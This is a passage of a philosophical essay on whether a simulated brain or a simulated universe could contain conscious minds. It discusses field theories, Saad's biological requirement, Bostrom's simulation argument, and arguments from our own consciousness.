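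The biochemist Nick Lane has a more biological theory in which fields play a role. In his view, the electrical potential across a bacterium's membrane gives it a simple kind of feeling, because the potential reflects how well the cell is doing. In animals, he thinks the important fields come from mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food and evolved from bacteria. He suggests that these fields may influence when neurons fire, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria.

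A well-known difficulty for field theories is that people remain conscious inside brain scanners. The magnet in a typical hospital scanner is about 3 tesla, roughly thirty trillion times stronger than the brain's magnetic field measured outside the head, which is around 10⁻¹³ tesla. A field theorist can reply that the magnet's field is steady, so it doesn't alter the changing pattern of the brain's field. But the scanner also switches weaker fields on and off rapidly while it takes pictures, which produces changing electric fields in the head, and the theorist has to explain why these don't disturb experience. The most promising explanation is that they change too fast for neurons to respond, but this works only if fields affect experience through their effects on neurons.

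A simulation may represent the brain's electromagnetic field as a list of numbers, but the computer's own field depends on its wiring and clock and looks nothing like a brain's. If a field theory of consciousness is true, a simulation on an ordinary computer lacks what experience consists in, however detailed the program is.

Engineers could try to add the missing field. They could fill a tank with salt water, put in a dense grid of electrodes, and let the simulation drive them so that the field in the water matches the one the simulated brain is supposed to have. If a pattern in a field is enough for experience, the tank would then contain an experience, even though no part of the apparatus is alive. The same would be true if the engineers disconnected the computer and drove the electrodes from a recording. The field would then repeat its earlier pattern and no longer respond to anything,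 like the neurons in Zuboff's story that fired on a schedule.

A field theorist who finds this hard to believe can also require the field to affect whatever produces it, as the brain's field may affect neurons. The engineers could meet this condition by putting sensors in the water to measure the field and send the readings to the computer, so that the simulated neurons respond to the real field instead of a calculated one. Under either version of the theory, the simulation could have a mind if it had the right physical equipment, none of which would need to be biological.

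### Which links with biology matter for machines

Seth, Wiese and the field theorists all draw on facts about how brains work. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most such facts don't settle whether a simulated brain could be conscious. For example, the discovery that human consciousness depends on the brain and not the heart was about both consciousness and biology, but it didn't show whether a machine could be conscious.

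The same is true of much more precise discoveries. Suppose neuroscientists found that one particular rhythm occurs when, and only when, a person is having an experience. Saad points out that this would leave at least two ways for a machine to be conscious without the rhythm. In humans, the rhythm might always accompany some functional state, and that state might be what matters. Or the rhythm might be enough for experience in humans, and something quite different, such as a state of silicon that no human can be in, might be enough in machines. So even if van Swinderen is right about flies and people, Godfrey-Smith needs a further reason to say that nothing else could produce experience.

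Philosophers have often asked whether experiences are identical with brain states. If every possible experience is, no machine without a brain could have experiences. But Saad notes that rejecting the identity wouldn't establish that such a machine could have them. A dualist could think that experiences are separate from anything physical and that the laws of nature link them only to living brains. Someone else could think that an experience depends partly on neurons and partly on what they are responding to outside the body. A functionalist could even think that the right organisation is all that matters and that only living tissue can have it.

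These views share what Saad calls the biological requirement, the claim that, given the actual laws of nature, a system has experiences only if it has biological states. He recommends it as a test, without arguing that it is true. When someone presents a new fact about brains, we can ask how much more likely the fact makes this particular claim.

By that test, the evidence against the simulated brain is weaker than it first appears. Field theories don't support the requirement, since a tank of salt water could satisfy them. Wiese's condition allows for artificial neurons, and Godfrey-Smith allows for an oscillation in some other material. Seth accepts the requirement, but the protective spikes and the quirks of individual neurons show mainly that brains are hard to copy. His claim that experience grows out of self-maintenance would support the requirement much more strongly, but it has the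 least evidence of any part of his case. He says the case isn't watertight and might be entirely wrong.

The requirement also doesn't rule out every simulated brain. Companies already sell devices in which living neurons exchange signals with a chip. Suppose engineers grew a whole computer with living cells as its switches, then used it to run the particle-by-particle simulation. This computer would meet the requirement because it would be full of biological states. Yet a defender of the biological view would be unlikely to agree that it must feel the simulated person's burnt finger, since the cells would be doing arithmetic and would have no rhythms or bodily regulation like a brain's. To justify excluding this computer, the defender has to explain which living processes matter and how they have to be organised, and nobody has yet done that in enough detail to determine which machines would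 qualify.

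## A brain simulated together with its universe

In the last case, the program simulates the person's body and surroundings as well as the brain. When the person touches a hot pan, the pan, the finger and the nerves between finger and brain are all stored numbers, and the computer updates them by the same physical rules. The set-up contains no living cells, and no camera connects the brain to anything outside the computer.

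A simulated finger can send the brain exactly the same signals as a robot's sensor, so the brain would go through the same states either way. Its thoughts may be about different things, as Putnam and Chalmers argued for the brain in a vat. But simulating the universe too gives critics no new reason to think that the brain feels nothing. The case is interesting mainly because people have wondered whether they live in such a simulation themselves.

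The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published an early version of this thought experiment in 1961. His space traveller, Ijon Tichy, visits Professor Corcoran, who keeps a row of iron boxes in his laboratory. Each box contains an electronic brain, and a drum of recordings supplies everything it sees, hears and touches. One box believes it is a young girl, and another believes it is a scientist. A third is considered mad in its world because it believes it is a box in a laboratory. Corcoran suspects he and Tichy are also boxes, in some other professor's laboratory.

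Lem stipulates that the boxes have minds, so a reader who shares Corcoran's suspicion has already accepted that a machine could be having the reader's thoughts.

### What Bostrom assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, turned this suspicion into an argument about numbers. A civilisation with enough computing power could run "ancestor-simulations", which are detailed simulations of the people who lived before it. Let p be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage, q the fraction of those that are interested, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the original history, the fraction of people with humanlike experiences who live in simulations is:

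f = pqN ÷ (pqN + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches this stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. Then pqN is 100, and f is 100/101, or about 99%. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches this stage, almost none that reach it are interested in running simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

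Bostrom expects N to be enormous because he estimates that a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, while simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take only 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total. The second estimate assumes that the program would simulate brains down to about the level of synapses, leave out the inside of the Earth, and fill in microscopic details only when someone looked. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, the operators could edit his brain or rewind the simulation a few seconds. A particle-by-particle simulation needs about 10⁴⁴ operations for each second of one person's life, so the same computer would take about 100 seconds to simulate one second of one brain. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on much coarser simulations having minds too.

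The formula counts only beings who have experiences, so Bostrom takes substrate independence "as a given". He says he needs only a weak version, on which a computer that reproduced a brain's computational processes in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would have experiences. On this assumption, the brain's chemicals can affect experience only by affecting the computation.

Godfrey-Smith and Seth doubt this assumption. If no simulated person has experiences, f is zero however many simulations anyone runs, so Bostrom's argument provides no evidence that a simulated brain has a mind. Chalmers makes the assumption explicit in his version. He concludes that we are probably simulated unless there is a "sim blocker", something that stops simulated humanlike beings from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. One sim blocker he lists is that conscious simulations are impossible.

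People can consistently accept that simulated brains could have minds without believing that they themselves are simulated. Chalmers suggests that even a sceptic should give a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that someone will make many of them, which together give a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure but thinks the second is far too high. The simulators would have to create billions of people in enough detail to include all their experiences, such as hot showers and skateboard crashes, and he sees little reason to expect anyone to do that.

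### The argument from our own case

Some people hear that a brain is simulated and conclude at once that it has no mind. One reply asks them to imagine that the brain is their own:

1. Suppose we learned tomorrow that our whole universe, including our brains, is a computer simulation.
2. We wouldn't conclude that we had never had a thought or a pain. Someone with toothache would still have it after reading the news.
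3. So if we are simulated, some simulated beings have minds.
4. So being simulated and having a mind are not obviously incompatible.

Chalmers has a similar reaction to the discovery. He told Nautilus that it might be shocking, but that life would go back to normal after a while.

A critic can run the argument the other way:

1. I am conscious.
2. Nothing in a pure simulation is conscious.
3. So I am not in a pure simulation.

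Chalmers rejects the claim that simulations can't be conscious, but he writes in *Reality+*, as quoted in Barta's *Zombies in the Basement?* (2024), that if it were true, "our consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from the start". Someone who accepts the claim could still be like Neo in *The Matrix*, with a living brain and simulated surroundings, but could infer from any conscious experience, such as a toothache, that no computer is simulating their brain.

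People often draw conclusions about the world from how they feel, as this argument does from a toothache. Suppose a man who feels fine an hour after lunch considers what he would conclude if he learned that his soup had contained a large dose of cyanide. He would conclude that cyanide is less dangerous than he had thought or that the report was wrong, not that he was dead. This doesn't show that cyanide is safe, and his good health is strong evidence that the soup didn't contain any.

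Both arguments start from the fact that we are conscious. They differ over whether to reject the claim that we are in a pure simulation or the claim that nothing in a pure simulation is conscious. The supporter of the first argument can't settle this by saying that we might be simulated, because "might" can mean only that we can't rule it out. Someone who hasn't checked may say that 91 might be prime, but 91 is 7 × 13, so it couldn't have been prime. Similarly, we may be unable to rule out that we are simulated even if no simulation could contain anyone with our experiences.

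Chalmers also told Nautilus that no evidence could prove that we aren't in a perfect simulation, because any evidence could itself be simulated. Telescope readings could be, but if the critic is right, a simulation can't supply an actual pain, so a pain could prove that we aren't in one. *Reality Minus*, a hostile review of Chalmers's book in The New Atlantis, makes the related complaint that his questions about virtual life are hardly questions at all for a reader who has already granted that virtual minds are possible.

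Some invented numbers show how much our own consciousness can tell us. Suppose a woman sets aside the fact that she is conscious. She gives a 40% chance that she is in a pure simulation and a 50% chance that simulations can't have minds, and she treats the two questions as independent:

| | Simulations can have minds | Simulations can't have minds |
|---|---|---|
| She is in a pure simulation | 20% | 20% |
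| She is not in a pure simulation | 30% | 30% |

Because she is conscious, she can rule out the top right-hand box. The other three add up to 80%, so the chance that she is simulated falls from 40% to 20/80, or 25%, and the chance that simulations can't have minds falls from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. But if she had started with a 1% chance of being simulated, the chance that simulations can't have minds would have fallen only from 50% to about 49.7%.

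So the argument from our own case supports the view that a simulated brain could have a mind only if we have a separate reason to think we are simulated. Bostrom's argument can't provide that reason, because he assumes that simulated people have experiences.

### Who has to explain what

The argument from our own case works better against someone who thinks that the word "simulated" by itself rules out a mind. If it did, the news in the first line would be nonsense, like news of a married bachelor. But people understand the news, and some worry that it is true. The critic therefore needs to identify something about pure simulations that would prevent anything in them from being conscious, just as we can explain that cyanide kills by stopping cells from using oxygen.

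*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* similarly requires critics to identify a causal and computational structure that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks. That wording is too narrow, because someone who holds the biological view may think the simulation lacks something that no description of structure captures, such as metabolism or an electric field. But they still have to say what is missing and why it matters, just as functionalists still have to defend their own theory.

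### Doubts from analogue brains

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, offer the critic two possible reasons. The first is that the brain seems to be partly analogue, working with continuously varying quantities, while a digital computer works with separate symbols. A neuron's spikes can have different effects depending on their size, though neuroscientists used to treat them as all or nothing. Summers and Arvan compare the brain to a mercury thermometer. A computer can assign numbers to the mercury's expansion without anything in the computer expanding.

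A digital thermometer has no expanding mercury either, but it still measures temperature, so this comparison has the same gap as the storm comparison.

Their second reason comes from panpsychism, the view that experience, or something from which experience is built, is a basic property of matter like mass or charge. They also discuss panqualityism, the view that qualities such as redness are basic properties of things and that we can become conscious of them. If either view is true, a mind like ours may need the right basic properties combined in the right way. A digital simulation might then have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. Summers and Arvan claim only that both views are serious enough that Bostrom can't take substrate independence for granted, not that either is true.

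That conclusion seems right, but panpsychism supports the critic less than it first appears to. The particles in a computer chip would have the same basic properties as those in a brain. The question would be whether they combine into a mind, and panpsychists don't agree on how this happens even in brains. Chalmers takes panpsychism seriously and still expects a simulated brain to be conscious. Summers and Arvan add that colours seem to vary continuously, as an analogue quantity does. But a film also seems continuous, though it shows only 24 separate pictures a second.

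If their doubts are correct, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. Summers and Arvan think few advanced civilisations would make many such brains with lives like ours, because people who enter virtual worlds usually prefer magic and adventure to boredom and illness. They also point out the disturbing possibility that the people around someone in a vat are only parts of the program. Even if Chalmers is right that someone in a vat has true beliefs about tables, that person could be wrong to believe that their own children feel pain.

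### The simulated philosopher

Suppose a philosopher in an unsimulated universe writes that she is conscious, that no simulation is conscious, and that she is therefore not in one. An accurate simulation of her universe would contain a simulated philosopher who writes much the same thing. If the biological view is right, the first philosopher's argument is sound and the second's conclusion is false, but nobody in the simulation is conscious, so nobody there has been fooled. If functionalism is right, the second philosopher is conscious and wrongly believes that she is not in a simulation.

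A functionalist may say that this discredits the argument, since the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion in the simulation. The critic can answer that the first philosopher's evidence is her pain, not the sentence she writes about it, and that the simulated philosopher has no pain. The functionalist is in the same position, because her own simulated counterpart would defend simulated minds in the same way whether or not it felt anything.

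Both theories therefore predict the same reports and arguments, so hearing them shouldn't make either theory more likely. But these reports and arguments do count against anyone who claims to know by introspection alone that he isn't simulated. He may know by introspection that he is in pain, but he can't learn what his brain is made of that way. To conclude from his pain that he isn't simulated, he also needs the premise that simulations feel nothing, which he can't learn by introspection.

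The reports would be harder to dismiss if the programmers had simulated a universe from its beginning. In a universe that began as a simulated cloud of gas, there would be no living brain to copy. If creatures evolved there and began to argue about why pain hurts, Block couldn't explain their words by saying that someone had designed them to mimic us.

A critic can still say that the programmers copied the laws of physics, and that these laws lead to talk about pain whether or not anyone feels it. That means accepting that a whole civilisation could invent the idea of pain, write poems about it and develop anaesthetics without anyone feeling pain. This is consistent, but harder to believe than the claim that one copied brain is repeating what its original would have said.

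### If physics is itself a computation

All these arguments assume that the living brain is not simulated. Barta points out that our evidence about living brains comes from ourselves. If we are simulated without knowing it, we have evidence only that simulated brains are conscious. He also considers the possibility that only simulated brains are conscious, in which case any conscious experience, such as a toothache, would show that we are in a simulation. He concludes that consciousness by itself is no evidence for or against our being simulated, because nobody has proved any of these views. But unproved views need not be equally likely, and Barta gives no reason to think that a mind requires a simulation.

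A universe could also be computational without anyone having built it. Some physicists and philosophers have suggested that particles consist of bits at the lowest level. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, notes that the simulation hypothesis fits well with such ideas. It suggests looking for signs of a finite grid or for rounding errors in the laws of physics. No one has shown that physics is digital. In quantum mechanics, some quantities come in fixed steps, but amplitudes vary continuously.

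If physics did turn out to be a computation, living and simulated brains would have more in common than they seem to:

- A living brain would consist of neurons, which consist of particles, which consist of bits.
- A simulated brain would consist of stored numbers in transistors, which consist of particles, which consist of bits.

If our universe were digital, our brains and a simulated brain would all be computed, though the simulated one would have an extra layer of computation beneath it. We have minds, so nobody could then say that computed things never do. Summers and Arvan concede that discovering that the universe is digital might undermine their argument. They reply that physicists haven't discovered this, and that even in a digital world our minds might be analogue and merely connected to it, like a brain in a vat. But then the digital brain inside a person's skull would not be the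 thing that thinks, which is hard to accept in a theory that began with facts about brains.

The biological view would survive, and improve, if its defenders said that minds need metabolism, whatever cells are ultimately made of. A living brain in a computed universe would still break down sugar, while a computer simulating a brain within that universe would only calculate the breakdown.

Some other objections would be harder to defend. Beisbart and Wiese object that simulated neurons affect one another only through shared hardware. If a single processor were running our universe, the same would be true of our own neurons, yet we are conscious. Beisbart and Wiese would have to say that only causal routes within a universe count, or take our consciousness as evidence that no such processor exists. The difficulty wouldn't arise if the bits were the most basic things there are, a possibility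 Chalmers distinguishes from bits that rest on something else. With no hardware beneath them, neighbouring bits could affect one another directly.

Bostrom allows that simulated civilisations might run simulations of their own. A simulated biologist inside one of our computers might look at a simulation on her own computer and say that it has no mind because it has no living cells. We could say the same about her. But if our universe were computed too, our cells would also be computed, so we would have to explain why one more layer of computation would leave her unable to feel pain or anything else.
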